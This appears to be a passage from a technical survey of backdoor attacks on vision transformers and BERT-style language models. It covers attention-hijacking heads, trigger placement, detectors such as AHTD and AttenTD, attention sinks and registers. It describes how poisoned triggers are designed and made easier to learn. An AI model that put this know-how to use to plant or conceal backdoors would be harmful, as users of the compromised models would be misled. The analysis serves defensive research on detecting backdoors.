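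On average over ten attacks, 96.5% of the 20 images with the highest counts were poisoned. A saliency map can therefore lead to the trigger in a transformer whose backbone learned it. This is only limited evidence for attention maps, because Grad-CAM is not an attention map and the top 20 of about 8,000 scored images are the clearest cases. The study also doesn't measure IoU. The figure was 99.5% with the same procedure on a ResNet-18, which complicates the contrast with CNNs.

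### Triggers on and off the patch grid

Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and fine-tuned pretrained models for one epoch. Fine-tuning, unlike training only the last layer, can change how a model attends, although one epoch at their low learning rate may not change it much. Their transformers were DeiT-T and DeiT-S, two small ViTs with the usual 16×16-pixel patches.

Their first trigger is a white square of 16 by 16 pixels in the top-left corner of the image, where it fills exactly one patch. The second is the same square moved 8 pixels to the right and 8 pixels down, so that it covers a quarter of each of four patches. The third is a Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image, with a blending strength of 0.04 in training and 0.2 at test time. The average attention maps of DeiT-T, taken over all its layers, showed a clear increase only for the first:

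| Trigger | Shift on the average map (DeiT-T) | Attack success, DeiT-T | Attack success, DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square filling one patch | Clear | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| White square straddling four patches | Not visible | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Blended picture | Not visible | 91.5% | 94.8% |

These rates count images from every class except the target, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 61.4% reported by Subramanya and colleagues. The second and third attacks succeeded on more than nine images in ten without an increase in attention large enough to see on an average map, so a backdoor does not need one. Subramanya and colleagues likewise reached 86% on ViT-Base with a blended Hello Kitty trigger, more than with the hidden patch.

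Alignment with the grid seems to matter a little. Moving the square off the grid lowered the attack success rate by 5.2 percentage points on DeiT-T and 2.3 on DeiT-S, while the rate rose slightly on the two ResNets that Yuan and colleagues tested. It also reduced DeiT-T's accuracy on clean images, from 70.8% with the aligned square to 67.6%. A plausible reason for the lower success rate is that an all-white patch gives the same token in every image, apart from what later layers mix into it, so one fixed key can match the class token's query each time. When the square straddles patches, three quarters of the pixels in each still come from the image, so the tokens vary. That would make the trigger harder to recognize as well as harder to attend to consistently, so the lower rate doesn't show that attention explains the drop.

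The maps do not rule out weaker concentration, limited to a few heads or layers. DeiT-T has 3 heads in each of its 12 layers. Suppose the class token gave all its attention to the trigger in one of these 36 heads and spread it evenly in the others. On a map of class-token attention averaged over all heads, a trigger that fills one patch would receive about 6.4 times an even share. If the trigger straddled four patches and that attention were split equally among them, each would receive about 2.3 times an even share, which is easy to overlook in a photograph where some patches stand out anyway. The straddling square may therefore attract more attention than the picture suggests. Adding up the shares of all four patches would be a fairer comparison, but Yuan and colleagues give no numbers for these maps.

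Averaging attention across heads can also hide a response to blended triggers. In *DetectViT*, Huang and colleagues mapped each head separately and found that a blended trigger made some heads attend broadly and others narrowly. These differences partly cancel when the heads are averaged.

A blended trigger covers every patch, so the share of attention on patches with the trigger is always 1. At a blending strength of 0.2, each pixel is four fifths original image and one fifth trigger, so attention to any patch goes to both. A map of positions therefore can't establish the claim of Huang and colleagues in *BackdoorIDS* that attention leaves the harmless content under blended triggers too. A map can show whether attention moves when someone adds the trigger, and Yuan and colleagues saw no effective change for their simple blend.

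A model can also detect a blended trigger without any patch standing out. Karayalçin and colleagues infer from their experiments on activations that a ViT must detect different features of a blended Hello Kitty image at different positions. Weak evidence from many patches could then add up in the class token, even if each patch received roughly its normal share of attention.

The two main studies conflict less than they first appear to. A 30-by-30-pixel trigger at a random position completely fills at least one patch of a 16-pixel grid about 87% of the time, so the hidden triggers of Subramanya and colleagues mostly resembled the aligned square, the only case where Yuan and colleagues saw attention increase. The IoU scores for those hidden triggers may not extend to smaller triggers that never fill a patch. Testing this would require measuring IoU for a single trigger size at many offsets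 from the grid and separating out the failed attacks.

There is also some evidence that triggers that do not visibly attract attention are harder to learn. When Yuan and colleagues halved the blending strength in training from 0.04 to 0.02, the attack success rate fell to about 21% on both DeiT models but stayed near 95% on both ResNets. Concentrated attention on the trigger might therefore help a ViT learn a backdoor, although a ViT can learn a strong enough trigger without it. However, a 2% blend is extremely faint, and ViTs may simply be less sensitive to faint patterns.

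Conversely, a trigger that attracts attention can fail. On DeiT-T, the aligned white square succeeded on 94.2% of images when 2% of the training data was poisoned, but on only 0.02% when 1% was poisoned. Yuan and colleagues show no maps for the failed attack, and they don't specify in their caption whether the published maps come from the original DeiT-T or a fine-tuned one. If a bright square that fills a patch already draws attention in the original model, then the model in the failed attack probably attended to the trigger without having learned to associate it with the target class.

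## Attention heads compared across many backdoored and clean models

Attention maps from one or two models can't show how common a pattern is, or how often clean models produce it too. In their study of attention hijacking, Lyu and colleagues addressed both questions by counting how often one precisely defined head behaviour appeared in 300 backdoored and 300 clean ViTs for each of two image sets, 1,200 models in all. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits on a plain background, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The triggers came in six shapes and measured 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels. Scaled to a 224-pixel image, they would be about 21 to 40 pixels wide, comparable to the 30-pixel hidden trigger of Subramanya and colleagues.

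### What counts as a hijacking head

Let $\tilde x$ be a triggered image with $n$ tokens, and let $t$ be the token that holds the trigger. A head $h$ meets the criterion on this image if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{j} A^{(h)}_{ij}(\tilde x)=t\right] > \alpha$$

The bracket equals 1 when token $i$ attends more to the trigger than to any other token, and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore the fraction of tokens that attend most to the trigger. Lyu and colleagues used loose thresholds for ViTs, setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 and requiring a head to pass on only five sample images.

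The sum runs over all tokens, so in a model with 64 patches the class token contributes only 1/65, or 1.5%, to the fraction. A head can therefore qualify even if the class token doesn't attend to the trigger, and a head in which only the class token attends to the trigger doesn't qualify, even if the weight is 0.99. The criterion also disregards the size of the weights. A token that gives the trigger 2% of its attention and every other token slightly less counts as much as a token that gives the trigger 90%.

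The difference matters most in the last layer, because the classifier uses only the class token from that layer's output. A last-layer head can therefore meet the criterion entirely through attention that doesn't affect the classification. Huang and colleagues instead use "hijacking" to mean that the class token's attention converges on the trigger in a layer's heads, so the two sets of results measure different things.

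Earlier evidence about the class token itself comes from a language model. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) averaged the heads of each layer in a backdoored BERT and found that the class token attended strongly to part of the trigger in layers 7 to 12. In the clean model, no token stood out in the later layers. The attack trained the class token to take a preset value whenever the trigger was present, so its attention to the trigger is less surprising than it would be after ordinary poisoning.

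### Counts on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Hijacking heads turned up in nearly all the backdoored models. The clean models differed sharply between the two image sets:

| | CIFAR-10, backdoored | CIFAR-10, clean | MNIST, backdoored | MNIST, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with at least one hijacking head | 99.33% | 17.67% | 96.33% | 64.33% |
| Hijacking heads per model, on average | 7.95 | 0.24 | 21.83 | 2.10 |

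Each group had 300 models, so the percentages for clean models correspond to 53 models on CIFAR-10 and 193 on MNIST, none of which had been trained to respond to the pattern.

A plausible explanation is that most of an MNIST image is empty, so a small bright pattern is one of the few things that differ from the background. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024) found that in many ViTs trained to classify, early layers attend more to similar tokens, while late layers increasingly attend to dissimilar ones. An odd patch on a blank background would then attract attention even in a clean model.

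The definition may add to the effect. Blank patches contain the same pixels and at first differ only in position, so their queries are likely to be similar and will often give the most attention to the same key. If 60% of an image's tokens are blank and their queries match the pasted pattern slightly better than anything else, the fraction can jump from near zero to 0.6, twice the threshold of 0.3. Patches in a photograph vary more, and so do their queries. This would explain a higher clean rate on MNIST even if the attention weights were small. Lyu and colleagues don't test this explanation, which would require repeating the count with higher thresholds or with digits on textured backgrounds.

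The presence of a hijacking head is a poor test for a backdoor on MNIST. Calling every model with such a head backdoored would classify 396 of the 600 MNIST models correctly (66%), compared with 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the same rule would classify 545 of 600 correctly (91%). But half of the models in the study are backdoored, far more than a user would expect among downloaded models. If 1% of models had a backdoor, finding a hijacking head would raise the probability that a model is backdoored to only 1.5% at the MNIST rates and 5.4% at the CIFAR-10 rates.

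The number of hijacking heads is more informative than their presence. On average, backdoored models have ten times as many as clean ones on MNIST and 33 times as many on CIFAR-10. Clean MNIST models average 2.10 hijacking heads, so at most 21% of them can have ten or more, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 2.10. The true share may be much lower. But the accuracy of a cut-off at ten can't be calculated from the published averages, because backdoored MNIST models average 21.83 and some unknown share of them may have fewer than ten.

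The counts also depend on the experimenters knowing which trigger to paste and which token to watch. A user who receives an unfamiliar model knows neither. Ordinary ViTs too have heads in which many tokens attend most strongly to the same token, which *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* calls a sink. A hijacking head differs in that this token is the trigger.

### Depth and distance

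Lyu and colleagues found the hijacking heads mostly in the deeper layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*. They split the image representation of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. The heads affected by patch triggers were concentrated in the last layer. Not every head there was affected, and some kept their normal roles, such as representing colour or location.

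He et al. also found that patch triggers mainly changed the heads, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly changed the MLPs in several late layers. All six trigger shapes in the ViT counts were small patches, so the counts cover only the type of trigger for which heads matter most. A survey of ViTs with blended or warped triggers would need a different criterion and could give quite different numbers.

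A second measurement concerns how far across the image a head reaches. The attention distance of a head is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention:

$$d^{(h)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$. A head that attends only to neighbouring patches has a short distance. In the backdoored ViTs, Lyu and colleagues observed longer distances when the trigger was present.

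Geometry explains at least part of this. On a square image with sides of length 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an average distance of about 0.52. If all patches attend to one corner, the average rises to 0.77, and if they all attend to the centre, it falls to 0.38. We would therefore expect the distance to increase when a head that used to attend locally or evenly starts attending to a trigger near the edge. The longer distances are consistent with the head counts but are hardly independent evidence, and a trigger in the middle of the image could shorten the distance in some heads.

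Any pasted patch may attract attention, so Lyu and colleagues also included a control with a random pattern that was not the trigger. A second control is to show the trigger to clean models. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) did this with a much larger network, CLIP ViT-L/14. The researchers fine-tuned it on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images poisoned with a BadNets patch, then used an algorithm that describes in words what each head's output represents. The trigger left the descriptions largely the same in the clean model but changed them profoundly in the backdoored model, especially in the deep layers. The descriptions cover the heads' output rather than their attention weights, but the result suggests that the CIFAR-10 contrast between clean and backdoored models is not limited to very small ViTs.

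### Switching the heads off

Counting heads shows that hijacking accompanies a backdoor. To find out whether these heads help to cause the wrong prediction, Lyu and colleagues deactivated them and measured the models again. The procedure, which the team had developed for BERT, removes more than ordinary head pruning does. In a standard transformer, the attention step updates token $i$ as follows:

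$$x_i' = x_i + W_O\left[\,o_i^{(1)};\ \dots\ ;\ o_i^{(H)}\right]$$

The bracket joins the outputs of the $H$ heads end to end, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that mixes them. Ordinary pruning sets a head's attention weights to zero, so $o_i^{(h)}$ vanishes, but the old value $x_i$ still passes through the skip connection. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* also sets to zero the part of the skip connection added to the head's output, to block all information passing through that head.

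In ViT-Base, which has 12 heads and tokens of 768 numbers, one head's part would be 64 numbers from every token. Those numbers don't belong to any one head, because $W_O$ mixes the heads' outputs before they are added to the token, and earlier heads and MLPs also add to the same numbers. Deactivation may therefore erase information about the trigger that reached the token by another route, which makes the result harder to interpret.

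The effect on the ViTs was large and fairly selective:

| Image set | Fall in attack success rate (points) | Fall in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.43 | 3.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23 | 4.85 |

Attack success rates cannot start above 100%, so after deactivation they were at most 44.6% on MNIST and 31.8% on CIFAR-10. The models still classified clean images nearly as well as before, which matters because a model that had stopped working would also have a low attack success rate.

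Lyu and colleagues report no control in which they deactivated the same number of randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much of the fall depends on choosing heads that attend to the trigger. A backdoor could be more fragile than normal classification, for example because it relies on one small pattern while an ordinary object offers many clues. Almost any damage to the late layers might then weaken the backdoor before it weakens normal classification. A fair control would deactivate random heads in the same layers as the hijacking heads, because those heads are mostly deep and deep layers may matter more to the backdoor in general.

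Comparing the two image sets gives a weak hint that it matters which heads are deactivated. Deactivating about 8 heads per model on CIFAR-10 lowered the attack success rate by more than deactivating about 22 did on MNIST. If the drop came only from general damage to the model, one might expect deactivating more heads to have the larger effect. Perhaps many of the MNIST heads attend to the trigger only because it stands out, as in the clean models, and contribute little to the backdoor. However, the tasks and models also differ, which could explain the result instead.

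In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the experiment on two chat language models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, but selected heads differently. They recorded each head's average output on triggered text, inserted it while the model processed clean text, and ranked the heads by the effect. Removing about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate by over 90%, so a small set of heads can be essential to a backdoor, at least in these models. But the ranking doesn't measure where a head attends, so it gives no reason to assume that the heads with the most attention on the trigger are the essential ones.

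Attention heads may not be the main component of a backdoor. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that MLPs were most important for the backdoor mechanism in the language models it examined. This finding is compatible with heads also being important if heads carry information about the trigger to the place where the model makes its prediction and MLPs turn it into the attacker's output, because switching off either would then stop the attack.

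### The parallel with BERT

The BERT study, by an overlapping team, applied the same kind of criterion to sentiment classifiers. The researchers first identified heads in which most tokens attend to one word or mark in clean text, then checked whether that focus moved to the trigger. They sorted the heads by their original focus: strongly positive or negative words, separators such as full stops and special markers, and all other words. Across four collections of reviews, 74 to 93% of the backdoored models had at least one head of a given type whose focus moved. In clean models, the figure was at most 1% for separator heads, 5 to 16% for heads that focus on strongly positive or negative words, and 12 to 28% for heads that focus on other words.

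Separator heads were the clearest sign of a backdoor, but no equivalent breakdown exists for the ViTs. Such a breakdown might help with MNIST, where a head that normally attends to the digit but shifts to the trigger would be more suspicious than one that always attends to whatever stands out from the background.

In the BERT models, too, most of the heads that shifted were in the last three of twelve layers, and pruning had the strongest effect there. On film reviews from IMDB, the researchers pruned each type separately. Removing the separator heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the heads that focus on emotional words and 6.0 for the others. The researchers suggest that separator heads had the largest effect because there were more of them, but their number alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. An average model had 13.9 shifted separator heads,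 4.9 of the emotional type and 7.0 others, so the gain per head was 1.6 points for the separators, compared with 0.4 and 0.9 for the other two types, although the effects of pruning several heads don't necessarily add up.

Pruning all three types together raised accuracy on triggered text by 21.7 to 32.0 points, depending on the collection, which is a smaller effect than in the ViTs. The attacks had started with success rates of about 97 to 100%, so 66 to 78% of triggered reviews still received the wrong label after pruning. The result is also less convincing than the ViT one because the study reports accuracy after pruning only for triggered text, and not for clean text as the ViT experiment does. General damage to the model could therefore account for the gain. These classifiers choose between two labels, so a model reduced to random guessing would gain nearly 50 points on triggered text.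 Neither experiment included a comparison with pruning random heads.

*Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by most of the same researchers, measured the size of the attention weights instead of counting where the largest weight fell. The average attention from all tokens to the trigger, over all heads, was 0.125 in backdoored models and 0.042 in clean ones. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, it was 0.890 in backdoored models and 0.210 in clean ones. In the same heads of the clean models, other words received 0.077. Hijacking in BERT is therefore very strong but limited to a few heads, and even a clean model has some heads that give the inserted word more attention than other words. The ViT counts on MNIST fit this pattern.

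They then rewarded randomly chosen heads during training for attending to the trigger. In one test, they poisoned 1% of the data without changing any labels, which makes backdoors hard to plant. The reward raised the success rate of a BadNets attack on BERT from 21.8% to 100%. Attention to the trigger can therefore make a backdoor easier to learn. Pruning doesn't provide this kind of causal evidence. The test doesn't show whether backdoors planted without the reward depend on the same concentration of attention.

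### From hijacking heads to a model detector

Lyu and colleagues used the ViT findings to build the Attention-Hijacking Trojan Detector (AHTD), which checks a model for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It first searches for patterns that make the model misclassify images, then checks whether any of them also produces hijacking heads. If one does, it reports a backdoor.

The order of the steps matters because almost two thirds of the clean MNIST models have a hijacking head, so the attention check alone would raise far too many false alarms. A clean model may attend to a pasted pattern and still recognize the digit, and the first step discards such patterns. Attention alone therefore can't explain the detector's performance, since a small pattern that reliably changes a model's predictions is already a sign of a backdoor.

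The first step of AttenTD, the BERT version, already looks for words that act like triggers. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of sentences and keeps those that change the predicted label for at least 90% of the sentences. It also tries phrases built from the most promising words, and only then examines the attention heads. The detector classified 94 to 97% of models correctly, compared with 45 to 73% for four competing methods. The experiments covered different types of classifier on top of BERT but didn't include the detector without its attention check, so the check's contribution to this accuracy is unknown.

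The search is also the weak point. When Lyu and colleagues applied AttenTD to the models they had trained to attend to the trigger, its accuracy was only 50 to 67%, although these models should have shown the attention pattern especially clearly. They explain that the detector's fixed word list doesn't contain rare or complex triggers. If the detector never inserts the right word, the heads behave normally and there is no abnormal attention to detect. Images have the same problem, since even a 3 by 3 patch allows far more patterns than a list of 5,486 words.

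## Attention peaks in transformers without a backdoor

An attention peak on a trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if similar peaks are rare in models without a backdoor. The MNIST head counts showed that a pasted pattern can attract attention in a clean model. In many ordinary pretrained ViTs, attention also concentrates on small areas of unaltered photographs, usually patches of sky, wall or other plain background.

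### Background patches with very large norms

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) linked these peaks to a few patch tokens with a much larger norm (vector length) than the rest. The paper studied DINOv2, a family of ViTs that Meta trained on images without labels. In the largest version, most patch tokens have a norm below 100 after the last layer, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. A 224×224-pixel image has 256 patches in this model, so about six would be high-norm tokens.

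High-norm tokens mostly occur where a patch looks like its neighbours, and more often near the border of the image than in the centre. At some positions, more than 20% of the tokens have a high norm. Anyone who always pastes a trigger in the same place near the border therefore needs to know how often high-norm tokens occur there in a model without a backdoor.

Darcet and colleagues also tested what information high-norm tokens hold. A linear classifier correctly identified a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. Yet a classifier given a single high-norm token identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. On ImageNet, the advantage was only about three percentage points. The researchers suggest that the network reuses patches with little content to store information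 about the whole image.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) disputes this for CLIP, finding that its high-norm tokens are very similar across images. Both findings could be correct, since two tokens can share a large common component and still differ enough for a classifier to tell the images apart. Either way, high attention on a patch of sky doesn't mean that the sky mattered to the prediction.

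### How the peaks form

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found the origin of the large patch norms in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They tracked the largest patch norm through the layers of a ViT-Base over 1,000 images. It jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and right afterwards the class token began to attend strongly to the affected patches. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active on these patches.

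To test whether such neurons cause the peaks, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the class token's last-layer attention both moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. An experimenter can therefore put an attention peak almost anywhere in a photograph without changing the image or poisoning the model.

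Softmax offers one explanation for why networks develop such peaks. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to add to a token still has to attend to something. Researchers call a token that attracts a large share of attention from many other tokens an attention sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two kinds. The first has a value vector close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. If a head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention and its output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

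$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 90% of the attention on the sink, an output of at most 0.1 and a longest value vector of 1, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.22.

The second kind has a value vector of normal length, so the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it. In the largest DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found the first kind mostly in early and middle layers and the second in deeper ones. Setting a sink's value vector to zero made little difference for the first kind, but removing the contribution of the second kind changed the final patch tokens. The two kinds look the same on an attention map. Sinks are specific to certain heads. In DINOv2-Large, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

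A simpler cause of some peaks is an abnormally long position vector. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose attention kept landing on the same few cells of the image grid. The learned position vector of one of these cells had a norm of 313, against a mean of 22. Subtracting the average attention map of many clean images would remove a fixed peak like this, but not one that moves with the background.

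### Which models have them

Darcet and colleagues saw the peaks in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (a family of ViTs trained on labelled images), but not in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Within DINOv2, only the three largest of six sizes had high-norm tokens, and these appeared only after about a third of training. *DINOv3* (2025) also reports high-norm patches in the background, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without measures against them.

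Small models can also have high-norm tokens. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models and found such tokens in the small DeiT-III and in OpenCLIP's ViT-Base, which had at least as many as a much larger OpenCLIP model. They also found that attention peaks don't always coincide with large norms. In DINOv2-Large, the dominant attention peak was at a patch with an ordinary final norm, so discarding high-norm tokens would not remove every misleading peak. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause an open question.

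This matters for the backdoor studies because they use similar models. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports high-norm tokens in a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, and Subramanya and colleagues attacked a ViT-Base of the same general type. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) shows many hot spots in irrelevant areas for DeiT-III. However, Yuan and colleagues used the original DeiT-T and DeiT-S, and the DeiT-III results may not carry over to those models.

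High-norm tokens probably don't explain the hijacking heads in clean MNIST models. Those heads attended to the pasted pattern, which stood out from its surroundings, whereas high-norm tokens tend to appear at patches that resemble their neighbours. A single white patch in a photograph would not obviously produce one. A larger white square is more likely to, because the patches inside it are identical.

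### What register tokens change

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, which hold no part of the image and are discarded at the end. In models trained with four registers, the patch tokens no longer had outlying norms and the attention maps became much smoother, while computation increased by less than 2%. Even one register removed the visible peaks. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers do not harm accuracy. The largest DINOv2 reached 87.3% on ImageNet with registers and 86.9% without.

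Registers mainly move the sinks off the image patches. In a DINOv2 with registers, Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink, mostly on the registers. Jiang and colleagues moved the large activations to an added blank token without retraining the model. OpenCLIP's accuracy stayed the same, and its attention maps matched object outlines better, with mean IoU rising from 34.7% to 40.0%. When they instead switched off the neurons that produce these activations, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model evidently needs a sink, but a token outside the image can serve as one.

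Smoother maps can be less accurate. In the same test, DINOv2 had a mean IoU of 33.9% when trained with registers and 38.3% without them. Shi and colleagues found a related problem in maps that score each patch by how similar its final token is to the class token. The highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object on 42.7% of images for a ViT, 41.5% for a ViT with registers and 68.4% for a ResNet. A random point lies inside the box about 61% of the time, according to Nishankar and colleagues, who used a different sample of ImageNet. Covering the top-scoring half of the patches hardly affected the ViT's accuracy. These scores are not attention weights, but they show that registers alone don't make every map of a ViT highlight the patches that matter.

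Registers also change how a rescaled map should be read. If registers receive 80% of the class token's attention, rescaling the patch weights to sum to 1 multiplies each by five. A patch with a weight of 0.02 then appears as 10% of the map, even though most of the head's attention went to the registers.

### Searching for the most attended region

When there are sinks, a search for the brightest region may return a patch of background on a clean image, which a user could mistake for a trigger. On a triggered image, a sink may be brighter than the trigger. In the earlier example, one head of twelve gave a trigger patch 0.9 of its attention, so the patch had a value of about 0.08 on the average map. If four of the other heads each give 0.5 to a patch of sky, the sky averages about 0.17, and the search picks it instead of the trigger.

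*SinkPruner* (2026) shows examples of such maps, in which the class token's attention peaks most sharply on high-norm tokens in meaningless background. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, removing the sinks in the image changed the attention map but left the answers nearly the same. A detector that uses the attention map could therefore classify a model differently even though the model's behaviour had barely changed.

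Gradient-weighted maps should be less vulnerable to the first kind of sink, because a negligible value vector also means a negligible gradient. Sinks of the second kind have normal value vectors, so they could still appear. Resistance to the first kind may partly explain how well Subramanya and colleagues located triggers with gradient-weighted maps, but they did not compare these maps with raw attention.

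### Triggers tuned to attract attention

In BadViT, Yuan and colleagues tuned the trigger to draw attention in an already trained model before they poisoned any data. The tuning was therefore meant to produce a peak on the trigger in a model without a backdoor. If the same peak appears after poisoning, the attention map alone can't show how much of it the backdoor added.

Yuan and colleagues found that six clean pretrained ViTs assigned images with the tuned trigger to the attacker's class at most 0.02% of the time, less often than random guessing among 1,000 classes would. After poisoning, all six models assigned these images to that class every time. As with the frozen backbones, attention to the trigger alone did not produce the attacker's class. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the clean models still recognized the original objects, so the trigger may have disrupted their predictions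 in other ways.

They also made six fainter versions of the trigger, also tuned to attract attention. A DeiT-T poisoned with the original trigger assigned at most 0.53% of images carrying a fainter version to the attacker's class. In models poisoned with the fainter versions, the original trigger activated the backdoor on 11 to 96% of images. So these backdoors can sometimes be activated by a different pattern, but tuning a pattern to attract attention isn't enough to ensure that it activates them. The evidence would be stronger with measurements of the attention each version received.

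The plain white square is a better test of whether poisoning itself creates a peak, because nobody designed it to attract attention. But a white square may also stand out in a clean model, and the published maps don't show whether it does.

The tuned trigger was much easier to learn. It succeeded on 95% of images when only 0.2% of the training data was poisoned, while the white square failed completely at 1%. The two patterns also differ in colour and texture, so attention, though the obvious explanation, may not be the only one. Shuffling the tuned trigger's pixels would keep its colours but remove most of its tuned structure, so the shuffled version would be a useful third pattern to compare.

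### Text, stickers and logos

Of the harmless additions to an image, text has the best measurements of attention. CLIP learned from captions, so writing the name of another object on a picture can make CLIP misclassify it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured the share of the class token's attention to the patches that fell on the text. In OpenCLIP's ViT-Base, most heads did not attend preferentially to the text. In a few heads, all in the second half of the layers, the share was more than two standard deviations above the average.

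These heads affect the prediction. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by their attention to text and switched off those whose removal made the model more robust, at most about 10% of all heads. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading text rose by 17 to 22 points in five models, while accuracy on the original pictures fell by less than one point. In ordinary CLIP models, then, a small addition to the image draws some heads' attention, and those heads help cause the wrong answer, much as the strong claim describes for backdoored models. The ordinary models learned this behavior from normal training data.

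The head most selective for text gave most of its attention to the class token itself when the image contained no text, and shifted it to the patches when text was present. The total weight on the patches separated pictures with added text from the originals with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887. Many of the originals with high values contained watermarks or copyright notices, so a trigger detector based on such a head would raise false alarms on ordinary stock photographs. Rescaling the patch weights to sum to 1, as Huang and colleagues do, would remove this signal, because the total would be the same whether or not the image contained text.

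Raw attention maps can be misleading even for text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) gives examples of heads that carry information about the text although their attention maps highlight other areas. Attribution maps, which estimate how much each region contributes, followed the text more closely.

A patch can probably also draw high attention without influencing the answer. Jiang and colleagues moved CLIP's high-norm tokens onto the text in about 1,000 pictures, and the share that the text led CLIP to misclassify fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text worked equally well. In their OpenCLIP experiments, the class token's attention moved with the high norms. If the same happened here, the text became one of the most attended parts of the picture when it stopped influencing CLIP's answer.

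Comparable measurements for stickers and logos are missing. Hufe and colleagues tested only text, and the studies of sinks and backdoors don't report how much attention a clean ViT gives to a harmless sticker. Text may be a poor guide to stickers and logos because CLIP's training rewards reading text, while training only on ImageNet labels may not.

### Same image, same pattern, two models

To isolate the effect of a backdoor, a study has to vary the model and the image separately. Huang and colleagues compare clean and triggered images in a backdoored model, which leaves open how a clean model would respond to the same trigger. A full comparison takes one set of images, with and without the pattern, and runs both versions through a clean and a backdoored model. Let $C$ be the share of attention on the patches where the pattern goes, with $b$ and $c$ for the backdoored and clean model and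 $t$ and $0$ for images with and without the pattern. The effect of the backdoor is then

$$D = \left(C_{b,t} - C_{b,0}\right) - \left(C_{c,t} - C_{c,0}\right)$$

The terms for images without the pattern account for sinks that happen to lie in that place. The clean model's response to the pattern accounts for how conspicuous it is. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Pattern | Clean model, without → with | Backdoored model, without → with | $D$ |
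|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 1% → 8% | 1% → 30% | 22 points |
| Tuned trigger | 1% → 60% | 1% → 65% | 5 points |

In the backdoored model, the tuned trigger has a brighter attention peak than the white square, but the backdoor accounts for much less of it. Part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, since a share of 60% has less room to grow than one of 8%. Comparing odds avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. In the example, the backdoor multiplies the odds of attending to the white square by 4.9 and to the tuned trigger by only 1.2.

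The clean model should start from the same pretrained weights and go through the same training without the poison. If the attack trains only the last layer, as in the main experiments of Subramanya and colleagues, $D$ is exactly zero for raw attention. A third model, trained on correctly labeled images that contain the pattern, would show whether familiarity with the pattern is enough to make the model attend to it. Clark and colleagues included a similar condition in their watermark experiments on CNNs. Researchers who analyze only successful attacks should use the same images for every model, because the trigger may stand out more in the images on which it works.

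Lyu and colleagues compared clean and backdoored ViTs on a large scale, but they counted attention heads and did not report shares of attention. The closest match to the design is a text experiment in *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which gave a clean and a backdoored vision-language model the same prompt containing the trigger word "zzzz". The clean model attended mainly to the marker at the start of the prompt, a common sink in language models, and the backdoored model attended mainly to the trigger. The backdoor had apparently redirected attention from the sink to the trigger. To test for the same effect in a ViT, a study would have to record attention on the class token, any registers and the background sinks as well as on the trigger.

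## Tracing trigger information into the class token

Researchers can also follow a trigger through a ViT without measuring attention, by comparing the tokens' values with and without the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues did this in 48 public ViT-Base models. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). In each case, 1, 5 or 10% of the training data was poisoned.

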